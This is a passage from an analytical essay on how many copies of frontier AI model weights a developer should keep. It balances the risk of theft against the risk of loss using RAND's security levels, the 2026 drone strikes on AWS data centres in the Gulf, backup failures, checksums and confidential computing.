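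At SL3, RAND says the weights should be kept in "a small number of centrally managed locations". It allows separate copies for training, research and serving customers, so it isn't recommending a single site. The number of copies depends on the work they're needed for, and RAND doesn't discuss how many it would take to survive a disaster. Several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each new full copy, and no more than 20 people should be able to make one.

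These rules would allow a developer to follow the arithmetic, because two or three sites are a small number and a backup that several people have approved and recorded isn't a stray copy. The conflict with the gunners' rule begins when a developer keeps adding sites for safety, or when staff make their own copies because they worry more about losing work than about theft.

#### Stray copies

One of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists is to take an additional, less secure copy. Some of these copies are backups or local copies that a team made for research and that the security staff don't know about or haven't protected properly. Others are left by accident, such as saved versions from training or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete.

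RAND's examples show how the problem arises with other data, though none involves the theft of weights. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups kept in a less secure environment than the main database. A thief stole a laptop containing copies of personal records on 17.5 million American veterans and serving military personnel. An unencrypted USB device that a Heathrow Airport employee dropped in the street in 2017 contained plans for protecting the Queen.

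In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that model weights, too, were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected this to become less common. Storing weights that way would not meet even SL2, which requires developers to keep them exclusively on servers.

A stray copy can undo one of the protections RAND proposes. At SL3, a developer may let researchers run any code on the weights if the server limits how much data can leave, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3's 4-bit weights would take about 400 years. But the limit applies only to the server that enforces it, so someone who finds a forgotten backup on an ordinary machine could copy the same file in an afternoon.

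#### What RAND leaves out

RAND's study doesn't cover availability, so its advice doesn't show that a developer with few copies is safe from losing them. RAND is trying to reduce q and says little about p.

Some of its measures could even increase p. At SL5, RAND wants developers to put security well ahead of availability. If a serious fault stops the service, for example, engineers shouldn't be able to connect outside equipment to the isolated network to fix it. SL5 also rules out any alternative way to recover a lost decryption key. This gives a thief one less way in, but an owner who loses the key also loses the weights, however many encrypted copies are left.

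### How developers use the levels

RAND explicitly published its levels as a guide rather than a standard, but companies and researchers now use them as a common scale. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind has recommended security roughly equivalent to SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and SL4 for the most serious, such as AI that does AI research with almost no human involvement. Anthropic says it has met its own standard, which calls for protecting its weights from theft by most attackers.

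*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, found that every policy it examined committed the developer to protecting weights from more sophisticated thieves as models became more dangerous. But Bengio and colleagues report that while some developers commit to stopping criminal groups and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, others have made no public commitment on security.

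The policies as a whole are still weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' policies against established practice in risk management. A company that adopted all the best practices found among them would score only 54%, three times the median. The scores cover all of risk management, so a developer with a poor score could still be guarding its weights well.

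Outsiders have to estimate how secure the companies are. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some far behind. A newsletter article from 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at about SL3. Both are informal judgements, but they agree that even the leading companies were not ready for a determined attack by a well-resourced state. If so, each extra site with typical security is another place where such an attacker could probably steal the weights.

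SL5, the top level, looks more achievable than it did in 2024, when RAND believed it was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built facilities that would run trained models at SL5, and argues that developers could build them today with proven technology. These facilities would have limited outside connections, software that operators can't easily change and tight restrictions on physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects rather than general use. A developer that needs a special building for each copy will probably not want many copies.

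Protecting weights from destruction gets much less attention. *AI Security Priorities* asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on. Among the ten most important areas, a national strategy to deter other states from theft or sabotage came first, protecting weights inside the chips that run them came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module to hold them came eighth. Apart from the mention of sabotage, none of the ten concerns the weights' survival. The respondents may consider backup a solved problem, and for an ordinary file it largely is.

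### The record of theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, and news reports since then don't appear to include one, so q is hard to estimate.

The leaks of the Meta and Mistral models, which RAND cites, seem to contradict this. Meta had given its 2023 language model to researchers who applied for access, and somebody soon posted the file online. Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of an early customer. Both files seem to have come from people who had received them legitimately, not from break-ins at the developers, so Bengio and colleagues presumably don't count the leaks as thefts.

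The distinction hardly matters to a developer deciding how many copies to keep, because both models got out through copies that the developer had allowed outside its own facilities. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they fit the view that the danger grows with the number of people and places that hold the file.

The absence of confirmed thefts is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose a dozen developers have each had weights worth stealing for three years, and each has a 2% chance of a theft in any year. The chance of no thefts in those 36 developer-years is 0.98^36, or about 48%. Even if the annual risk were 8%, it would be about 5%. A few years without a known theft therefore can't show whether the true risk is negligible or uncomfortably high.

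There may also have been thefts that nobody discovered or made public. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone detects them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

Attackers are interested in AI companies. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two incidents at Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. In the second, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the firm's research machines, then used it to reach those machines. They took datasets and what Greig calls other AI-related data. Greig doesn't mention model weights among the stolen material, but the incident shows that thieves can get in through a supplier's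 site instead of the company's own.

A rival can also gain some of a model's value without stealing the file. In distillation, a company sends a model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to three American agencies, six Chinese firms used this method on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The attackers use the same service as ordinary customers, so storing the weights at two sites or twenty makes no difference to them. A rival that can get most of what it wants this way has less reason to risk stealing the file, which might lower q a little. But a distilled copy usually only approximates the original.

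### Whether well-guarded sites add much risk

A developer might object that extra copies need not be as risky as the 2% in these calculations implies, because the company chooses where to keep them and how to protect them. An encrypted backup in a vault, which nobody needs to touch for months, should be much harder to steal than a copy used to answer customers' questions.

The arithmetic supports this objection. If the sites have different risks of theft, q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance that a thief gets the model is

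1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

Suppose the main site has a 2% risk of theft and the developer adds two vaults with a risk of 0.1% each. The total risk of theft rises only to 2.2%, compared with 5.9% for three ordinary sites, and the chance of losing all three copies is 0.0125% in both cases. With sites this secure, even a developer that fears theft far more than loss should want a second copy. If the second site's risk of theft is 0.2%, the extra copy is worthwhile unless theft would be more than about 24 times as bad as losing the model.

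The total risk of theft can never be lower than the risk at the worst site. Suppose two sites each have a risk of 2%, and the third, a neglected backup, has a risk of 10%. The total is then 13.6%. If the developer spends heavily to cut the risk at the main site from 2% to 0.2%, the total falls only to 12%. Deleting the backup instead would bring it down to 4%.

Independence is also a generous assumption here, because a thief can choose where to strike. A thief who knows about all three sites will go to the neglected backup, so the model is about as easy to steal as the copy at the weakest site. Destroying the model is harder because it means destroying every copy, which is about as hard as destroying the one at the strongest site.

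At SL3, RAND expects at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from a public space to the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders (it suggests hourly) and regular searches for unauthorised devices. A developer has to keep this up at every site for as long as the weights are there, including the site it hopes never to use. People tend to neglect such places, and RAND's examples of stray copies suggest that they neglect backups too.

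The formula can also overstate the danger of extra copies. If the most likely thief is an administrator whose credentials open every site, the developer already faces that risk with one copy, and a second adds little. If every theft happens this way, the chance of theft stays at 2% however many sites there are. But an administrator who can read every copy may also be able to delete every copy, in which case extra sites protect the model from destruction much less than p^n implies.

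## When several sites fail together

The calculations that favour a second and third copy assume that sites fail independently. Data centres can stand much farther apart than magazines, which should help, but in 2026 a cloud company permanently lost customers' data in a region where it had three separate sites.

### Regions and availability zones

The company was Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, which rents out computers and storage. AWS groups its data centres into regions, such as Ireland or Bahrain, and divides each region into availability zones. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, a zone is one or more data centres with their own power supply and network connections. The zones in a region are many kilometres apart, but all within 100 km of each other.

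The upper limit on distance keeps communication between zones fast. A bank may want every transaction saved in two zones before treating it as final. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a message and its reply take about one millisecond over 100 km, but about 50 milliseconds over 5,000 km. Copies of model weights don't need to be so close together, because the file stays fixed between updates and a copy on another continent is as current as one across town.

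AWS designs its zones so that a power cut, severed cable, earthquake, fire, tornado or flood shouldn't affect more than one of them, but its examples don't include war.

A region with three zones also doesn't necessarily hold every customer's data in all three. AWS's *Zonal services* explains that with some products, including virtual disks, the customer chooses a single zone and the product runs independently there. A customer who does this and makes no other copy has only one store.

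### The strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, a few days into the American and Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone struck near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

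404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes AWS's first statement, which mentioned only "objects" that had struck a data centre and started a fire. The fire department then shut off the building's power and its generators. Later updates, which a monitoring service copied in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, describe structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting.

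Two of the three zones in the UAE were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services had trouble because they depended on the other two. Several large banks suffered outages, as did Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app.

Bahrain at first seemed less badly hit, with only one zone affected. AWS described a localised power problem, expected repairs to take many hours and told customers to use the other zones. It soon lengthened the estimate to at least a day, then stopped giving one. By 2 March it was also advising customers to copy their data out of the region. Drone activity disrupted the region again later that month, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*.

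In April Bahrain lost a second zone, and the whole region became unavailable. On 6 May MongoDB, which runs its customers' databases on AWS, told them in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain. AWS still hoped to repair the damage. It had said on 30 April that restoring normal operations would take several months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

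On 15 September AWS announced that some of the data was beyond recovery. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, sets out the two statements, one for each region. What happened to a customer's data depended on where the customer had kept it:

| Where the data was | Position on 15 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only in the UAE zone called mec1-az2 | AWS could not restore it |
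| In other parts of the UAE region | AWS was still working on recovery |
| Only in the Bahrain region | AWS could not restore it |
| Also in a working region elsewhere | The customer could use the other copy |

AWS hasn't said how much data it lost or how many customers were affected. It said that most customers in Bahrain had moved out before the second zone failed. None of these accounts mentions the loss of a frontier model's weights.

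### Why another region helped when another zone did not

Zones protect well against accidents but less well against attackers. A fire in one building doesn't make a fire 30 km away much more likely, but someone who has attacked one of a company's buildings has shown the means and motive to attack another.

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by Jarnecki and Sylvia of the defence think tank RUSI, considers it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the data centres in the UAE. It notes that an Iranian news agency then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the facilities of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Splitting copies between two American cloud companies in the Gulf would therefore have left both copies exposed to the same enemy.

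Bahrain's main island is only about 50 km long, so no zone there could have been placed outside the war.

The two zones in Bahrain failed weeks apart, which makes the earlier calculation about replacing lost copies less reassuring. With two copies and a week to replace a lost one, the chance of losing both in a year was about 0.01%. That figure holds only if the first loss doesn't put the surviving copy in greater danger. Suppose the survivor has a 10% chance of being destroyed during that week because the same attacker is still active. The annual chance of losing both then rises to about 1%, four times the risk with two independent copies that are never replaced.

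But those weeks also gave customers time to copy their data, and most did. A developer could do the same with model weights if it had somewhere safe to send them and could still reach a working copy. Copying the file is quick, so even a short warning would be enough if the approvals were ready.

Copies in distant regions survived because the drones could not reach them. The nearest other region was not a safe choice, since the attack damaged both the UAE and Bahrain on the same day. AWS recommended moving to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific region.

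Customers had to arrange these copies themselves. After its website went down, the business news service EnterpriseAM brought it back by moving to another AWS location and manually restoring the missing data from its office systems. A copy kept outside the cloud provider can be as useful as one in another region.

### Whether the law kept copies at home

Some customers may have had no copy abroad because data-residency rules require certain organisations, such as banks and government agencies, to keep sensitive data inside the country. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), by an analyst at the research firm TeleGeography, states that customers under such rules could not legally move their data to a working region and had to put up with the outage.

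This claim is too strong for banks in the UAE, because by 10 March the country's central bank had issued short-term certificates that let them move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Semafor found no similar relaxation elsewhere in the Gulf, which would include Bahrain.

Permission to move data may also come too late if it is granted only after an attack. Abuwasel (2026), a lawyer who practises in the UAE, points out in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that moving data out of a building with wrecked servers and no power is practically impossible. He warns that a company that kept its backups in the same region to comply with the law might lose them permanently.

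In March he was describing a risk, not a known case. No public account traces a particular loss to a residency rule, and AWS hasn't explained why the remaining customers had no copy elsewhere. The rules probably deterred some customers from making one, but others may have gone without because of cost or neglect.

Model weights are not bank records, so these rules would seldom apply to a developer. But a government that regards weights as a strategic asset might well want every copy on its own soil, which would expose all of them to the same war. Estonia avoided this problem in 2017 by backing up its tax and land records in Luxembourg, in what people call a data embassy. According to EnterpriseAM, a country with a data embassy keeps exclusive jurisdiction over the data while another country hosts it. A similar arrangement for weights would need a host that the developer's government trusted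 not to steal them.

### A fire with no second site

South Korea lost government data in a fire on 26 September 2025, seven months before the second Bahrain zone failed. The fire started in a lithium-ion battery while workers were moving the batteries at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that runs systems for much of the national government.

The interior ministry eventually counted 709 systems out of service, 96 of which the fire had damaged directly. Most had backups. The exception that drew the most attention was G-Drive, an online store where about 125,000 civil servants kept their working documents. The fire destroyed all 858 terabytes stored there. Officials said G-Drive had no outside backup because of its large capacity. Some of the final documents survived because the government kept them in a separate approval system.

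At the $25 per terabyte per month used earlier for ordinary cloud storage, a second copy would have cost about $21,000 a month. This excludes the network and the work of keeping the copy up to date, but it's still a small sum for a national government. G-Drive was also about 150 times the size of Kimi K3's 16-bit weights, and its contents changed every working day, so a developer has even less excuse for not keeping a second copy of its weights.

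Adding sites is therefore the right response to a risk like the one in Daejeon, where a single copy in another city would have saved the documents. In Bahrain, another site in the same country would probably have helped little.

### The cost of a shared cause

A small change to the earlier formula accounts for events like these. As before, p is the chance that a given site loses its copy, which is 5% in these examples. Let b be the fraction of this risk that comes from events that strike every site at once. Reliability engineers call b the beta factor.

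Each site's risk then has two parts. A shared event, with probability bp, destroys every copy. Separate misfortunes, each with probability (1 − b)p, destroy one copy at a time, and the developer loses everything only if all n sites suffer one. The chance of total loss is therefore about

bp + ((1 − b)p)^n

It's an approximation because it counts twice the tiny chance that both things happen in the same period.

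Suppose b is 0.1, so a tenth of the risk at each site is shared. With three sites, the first term is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, and the second is 0.045 cubed, or about 0.009%. The total is 0.51%, nearly all of it from the shared risk. That is about forty times the 0.0125% that the formula for independent sites gives.

| Sites | b = 0 (independent) | b = 0.01 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
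| 2 | 0.25% | 0.30% | 0.70% | 2.56% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.062% | 0.51% | 2.50% |
| 4 | 0.000625% | 0.051% | 0.50% | 2.50% |
| 10 | almost zero | 0.050% | 0.50% | 2.50% |

The risk never falls below bp, however many sites a developer adds. A fourth site reduces the risk very little, even when only a hundredth of it is shared.

When b is 0.1, adding a fourth site to three lowers the chance of total loss from 0.509% to 0.500% but raises the chance of theft from 5.9% to 7.8%. Halving b instead, perhaps by moving one copy out of a war zone, lowers the chance of total loss to 0.26% without giving thieves another target. Once a developer has two or three copies, it should usually spend its effort on making them less alike.

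A second copy can still be worthwhile when the sites share causes of failure. With b at 0.1, it is worthwhile if losing the model would be at least 0.46 times as bad as having it stolen, compared with 0.41 times when the sites are independent. For a third copy, the threshold rises from about 8 times to about 10. Extra copies reduce the risk of losing the model by nearly as much as they would if the sites were independent, but much more risk remains.

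Nobody has measured b for model weights, and 0.1 is only an illustration. The true value depends on which sites a developer chooses. It might be 0.5 or higher for two zones in Bahrain during a war, but it could be very low for drone attacks on one site in Bahrain and one in Ireland. The formula also assumes that a shared event destroys every copy, although a real one might destroy two out of three.

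### Causes that distance does not remove

In sympathetic detonation, the blast weakens as it travels. A command to delete a file works just as well from 10,000 km away. A developer could keep copies on three continents and still have a high value of b, for any of these reasons:

- The same administrator account controls every site.
- Every site runs software with the same flaw.
- One insider has access to all the copies.
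- Every copy is encrypted, and a single service holds the key.
- A system automatically copies a corrupted or altered file from one site to the others.

Code Spaces, a company that stored programmers' code, went out of business in June 2014 after an attacker got into the control panel for its AWS account. When the company tried to regain control, the attacker deleted most of its data and backups, including some that the company described as offsite. Any distance between the copies gave no protection, because the same login could reach them.

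AWS itself provided an example of the second in October 2025. In its Northern Virginia region, it used an automatic program to update the DNS records of a major database service, which translate the service's name into network addresses. AWS says it ran the program independently in three zones for safety. But all three instances changed the same record, and the program had a timing flaw. A slow instance replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, and another instance then deleted the old set as out of date. This left the service with no addresses, so customers' programs couldn't find it.

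The outage made data unreachable but didn't destroy it. Analysts at theCUBE Research say that zones are designed to isolate failures of power, networks and hardware, but still share control systems, DNS and identity services. If a site can't check who is asking for a file, it may be unable to release the file to anyone, including its owner.

Insiders are harder to guard against, because somebody has to be able to manage the copies. RAND's limit of 20 people who can make a full copy is meant to prevent theft. To protect against destruction, a developer could prevent any one person from deleting the copies at every site, and require a waiting period before any deletion takes effect. The waiting period would also help if an attacker stole an administrator's password.

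Extra encrypted copies don't help if the only key service fails permanently. Sharing control of the key is a separate decision from choosing where to keep the file.

Making the sites less alike can help thieves. If two sites use different storage software, a single flaw is less likely to destroy both copies, but a thief needs a flaw in only one of them, and the security team has two systems to understand and update. A developer that worries mainly about theft might prefer the same well-tested software everywhere, plus one offline copy.

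### When copying spreads the damage

Automatic copying differs from the other shared causes of failure because developers install it to keep data safe. If one site's disk fails, another already has the latest version. But the system can't distinguish a legitimate change from a mistake or sabotage, so if someone deletes or alters the file at one site, it may make the same change at all the others within milliseconds.

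According to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), AWS engineers planning the company's second region considered connecting the regions into a seamless global network. Its storage service would have been "one big S3", with customers able to change their data from either location. The engineers realized that errors could spread between regions and cause a very large outage, so they kept the regions separate.

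A small error in a model's weights can do a lot of harm. In one common 16-bit format, flipping a single bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into a number with 37 digits, which might well ruin the model's output. Somebody would probably notice that quickly, but subtler sabotage by an insider could go unnoticed for months while the system copied the altered file to every site.

Comparing the copies doesn't reveal this kind of damage, since they all match. To detect it, a developer can use a checksum, a short value that a program calculates from the whole file. With a modern cryptographic method such as SHA-256, changing even one bit gives a different value, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same value as the first. The developer calculates the checksum when it approves the model, stores that value somewhere safe, then recalculates it from time to time and compares the two. At one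 gigabyte per second, reading the 16-bit version of Kimi K3 would take about an hour and a half.

Checksums work particularly well for weights because the approved file shouldn't change at all, so if its checksum changes, something has gone wrong. A bank can learn very little from a new checksum of its records, because they change all day.

An attacker who can change both the file and the stored checksum can make them match again. The developer should therefore keep the checksum under separate control, or have someone sign it with a cryptographic key that the storage administrators don't have. A checksum also can't help if the insider altered the weights before anyone calculated it, because the sabotaged copies at every site would match it.

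Once the damage is detected, the developer needs an older version to restore. A storage system with version history keeps the previous file when someone overwrites or deletes it, but it must keep that file until someone notices the damage. If an insider alters the weights in January and nobody checks until June, a system that discards old versions after 90 days will have only bad copies left. An attacker with full administrator rights may also be able to erase the history, unless the system refuses all deletions for a fixed period.

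An offline copy protects against an attacker who controls everything on the network. The developer writes the weights to a disk or tape, checks them against the checksum, disconnects the device and locks it away. No automatic system can then overwrite the copy, and no one can delete it with a stolen password. Someone still has to read it back occasionally, because disks and tapes can fail in storage and the developer might not find out until it needs the copy.

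Old versions and offline copies need the same protection from thieves as the copies in use. A hacker abroad can't reach an unconnected disk, but an insider could carry it out in a coat pocket. Encryption makes the disk much less useful to a thief who doesn't also have the key.

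## Storing weights and using them

The argument's fourth premise is that what survives can still be used. An encrypted backup that survives a disaster is useful to its owner only with the key and a large installation of chips to run the model, just as a battery needs guns to fire its surviving shells.

### What a surviving copy needs

To restart a model after losing a site, a developer needs accelerators with enough memory, electricity, cooling, a network connection to its customers, the decryption key and the right software. The software includes the code that defines the model's architecture, the table that converts text into tokens, and programs written for a particular make of chip. Unlike the accelerators, the software is small and costs little to copy.

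At Battery Cheves in 1863, the crews could not fire because they had lost their primers as well as their powder. A developer could end up in the same position if it kept the weights in three vaults but lost the only working version of its serving software in a fire. The US Army advises storing the components of complete rounds together. This advice also suits serving software, so every backup of the weights should include a copy of it. The decryption key should be stored separately, because a thief who finds it with the encrypted file can decrypt the weights.

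A strike on a large data centre is more likely to interrupt the service than to destroy the only copy of the weights. A developer with a second copy can send it anywhere in about an hour, but replacement accelerators have to be shipped. If most of the service ran from the site that was hit, it could be down for months, which is how long AWS expected its repairs in the Gulf to take. The developer could try to rent replacements, but the strike might also have left many other companies looking for the same chips.

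Computing capacity is more like ammunition than the weights are, in that each data centre holds only part of the total. A developer that loses one of four equal sites keeps three-quarters of its capacity. The first premise therefore holds for computing capacity, though not for weights, so capacity is often the part most worth dispersing.

#### How much spare capacity to buy

If a developer wants to serve all its customers even after losing any one of n equal sites, the other n − 1 sites must be able to carry the full load. Total capacity must therefore be n/(n − 1) times what customers need. With two sites, the developer must buy twice as many accelerators as it normally uses, but with four it needs only a third more than it normally uses.

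But every site that serves customers also needs a copy of the weights, so the risk of theft rises as before. The table uses the same invented 2% chance of theft at each site.

| Sites | Spare capacity needed | Service left after losing two sites | Chance that a thief gets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | none | 4.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% | 18.3% |

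Ten sites need little spare capacity, and losing two would be a nuisance rather than a disaster, but it would also happen more often. If each site has an independent 5% chance of destruction, the chance of losing at least two is 8.6% with ten sites and 0.25% with two.

Two or three copies gave almost all the available protection for weights alone. Going from three sites to four or more is still worthwhile for capacity, because accelerators are expensive and each additional site reduces the number that must stand idle, so a developer's finance department may want more sites than its security team does.

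The developer can avoid some of this conflict by spreading out the accelerators without spreading out the weights. It could serve customers from two sites and use a third for other work, such as experiments with less sensitive models. If one of the first two failed, the developer would send the encrypted weights to the third. Kimi K3, a 1.56-terabyte download, would take about 20 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link. This only works if the third site already has suitable guards, software and approvals, and if someone has tested the whole procedure. The switch would also interrupt service, which many customers would accept but a hospital might not.

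### From storage to the chip

A developer following RAND's advice for SL2 encrypts the stored weights with a key of at least 256 bits and keeps that key in a separate key management system. Anyone using the key has to prove their identity. The developer also encrypts the weights whenever they cross a public network. Up to this point, someone who copies the file can't read it without the key.

The weights become readable when a server loads them. The server obtains the key, decrypts the file and passes the weights to the accelerators, which multiply them by numbers representing a customer's request. Ordinary chips can't do this multiplication efficiently with encrypted weights, so *AI Security Priorities* describes the period of use as a window of vulnerability that ordinary encryption doesn't close.

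| Stage | On an ordinary server | With working confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| On disk | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Crossing a network | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| In the server's memory during loading | Readable | Hidden from the rest of the machine |
| In the accelerators' memory | Readable | Hidden from the rest of the machine |

"Readable" here means readable by someone with enough control over the machine, such as an administrator or an intruder who has taken over its operating system. A customer sending questions to the model sees only its answers.

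A popular model's weights stay decrypted in the accelerators' memory day and night, whereas a backup can remain encrypted for years. The developer can check the backup for damage without the key by calculating a checksum of the encrypted file. But a matching checksum doesn't prove that the key still works, so somebody should occasionally decrypt the backup on a secure machine and make sure the model runs.

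### Backups and serving copies

A model's owner can choose how many dormant backups to keep by weighing the risk of loss against the risk of theft. The number of serving copies depends on how many people use the model and where they want it to run.

Suppose each installation of a model needs 64 accelerators, the minimum Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. If demand requires 6,400 accelerators, there will be 100 complete sets of weights in memory. If they are all in one building, a fire would destroy them all. Even a power cut would erase them, since this memory holds data only while powered, and the operator would have to reload the model from disk. A hundred copies in one building count as one for survival, and roughly the same is true for theft, because the same guards and administrators look after all of them. Protection therefore depends on the number of sites and the number of separate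 groups who control them.

Customer demand increases the number of places that hold the weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI companies face requests to run their most valuable models on infrastructure that the customer controls, including clouds that stay within one country's borders. *AI Security Priorities* also mentions companies that want the model on their own servers, and internet providers that could run it close to users to reduce delays. Each arrangement puts the weights in another building, often one staffed by people who don't work for the AI company.

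Some developers already depend on other companies' clouds. *AI Security Priorities* describes OpenAI working with Microsoft on Azure, and Anthropic with Amazon on AWS, to protect models while they serve customers. This shows where some of the serving happens, but not how many data centres hold the weights. The number of companies selling access to a model does not show this either, because a marketplace such as OpenRouter can pass requests to someone else's machines without holding any weights, and a single cloud provider may run the model in several regions.

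A developer with ten serving sites still needs backups. The same system updates all the serving copies, so one mistake could replace every one of them. Operators also remove old models from their servers when customers move to new ones. An offline backup outside the serving system avoids both problems and adds very little risk of theft. Keeping it in a vault with a 0.1% chance of theft raises the overall chance from 18.3% to 18.4%.

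The gunners' rule is therefore easiest to follow for dormant backups, where it has the fewest drawbacks. But most of the risk of theft comes from the copies used for serving, which a developer keeps mainly to meet demand.

### Protecting weights in use

#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing hides the data a program is using from the rest of the machine. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the processor protects even from the operating system and the machine's administrators. The processor encrypts the area's memory and restricts what can enter or leave. It can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software is running inside.

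RAND includes confidential computing in SL4 and sets conditions for using it with weights. The protected area must resist physical as well as software attacks. It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release that key. It may run only code that reviewers have audited and signed, and that code must output nothing except the model's answers. In 2024, the versions available for AI accelerators did not protect against physical attacks.

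The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on other points but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. They thought it was feasible in the near term, though not yet ready for commercial use.

Two years later, major cloud providers and chipmakers offer the basic technology, but *AI Security Priorities* still finds a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. The industry has no common format for attestations, engineers find it hard to monitor a system they aren't allowed to look inside, and most of the work covers running models rather than training them.

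If the technology works well, it could reduce the risk that each extra site adds. Suppose it cuts the risk of theft at each site from 2% to 0.2%. Ten sites would have a combined risk of about 2%, the same as one ordinary site. But a developer would probably buy the same kind of chip for all ten, and a serious flaw in that chip would expose every copy. The technology also makes it more acceptable to run a model on hardware that someone else owns. Developers may respond by allowing many more copies, which would offset some of the reduction in risk.

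RAND's conditions also affect recovery. If a key exists only inside one machine, the weights encrypted with that key are lost when the machine is destroyed. This doesn't matter for a serving copy, which the developer can replace, but a backup needs a key that survives the loss of any one machine.

#### Releasing keys only to approved machines

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for models that run outside the developer's data centres. Imran Siddique, its chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that it "protects the model from the customer". The developer signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet, and the weights stay encrypted until the machine proves it meets them.

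The procedure has four steps:

1. The software that wants to run the model asks a separate service, the key broker, for a challenge that it can use only once.
2. The machine's processor, and its accelerator if the conditions require it, produces an attestation that ties the challenge to the running software and to a temporary key for this launch.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the attestation is recent.
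4. If everything matches, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only the approved software can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The single-use challenge prevents a machine from presenting an old attestation. The developer can also withdraw access if the conditions change, but that won't recover weights that someone has already copied.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers in the Azure and Google clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because, as Pogorelec explains, it runs both the broker and the protected software in a single ordinary program, with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests check that the logic works as written, but they skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. A developer would have to run a separate test on the machines it planned to use.

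Better tests won't help if an attacker has extracted a signing key from a chip, because signatures made with that key look exactly like genuine ones. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE acknowledges this research without claiming to have an answer. The standard is therefore a more convincing safeguard against a customer who might break a contract than against a state that can take the chips apart.

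If the broker runs only at the destroyed site, approved machines elsewhere cannot get a key. A routine software update could also stop them from getting one if it changed what they report and nobody had approved the new version. A developer that wants its weights to survive should therefore run the broker in more than one place and regularly test whether the backup site can obtain a key.

#### Limits on outgoing data

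RAND's SL4 requires developers to store weights only in protected set-ups, each with a few carefully managed outside connections. A set-up may be a single machine or an entire data centre, and a developer may have several, each with its own copy. Guards and digital systems must prevent any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval. Nobody may bring phones or laptops nearby.

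All requests and answers have to pass through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. Changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that several people have a chance to notice and block a malicious change. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements, although a more specialised service might. If standard services can't, a developer can't simply offer an SL4 model on every large cloud.

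SL4 also calls for hardware, such as low-capacity cables, that limits how much data can leave. RAND gives the example of limiting a year's total output to 5% of the size of the weights. For the 1.4-terabyte 4-bit version of Kimi K3, that would be 70 gigabytes.

At roughly four bytes of text per token, 70 gigabytes is 17.5 billion tokens a year, or about 550 a second. If each person receives 50 tokens a second, the set-up can serve 11 people at once. This might be enough for a small research team, but not for a commercial service. A developer could add more set-ups, but each would contain the same file, so a cautious developer would apply the limit to the combined output of all the set-ups.

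RAND says that the right threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The example suggests that the second group had a point about the harm to normal work when a model is popular. The limit is much easier to apply to a backup, because a backup doesn't need to send anything out.

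Researchers are also developing ways to detect attempts to smuggle weights out (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*).

#### Isolated networks and sealed hardware

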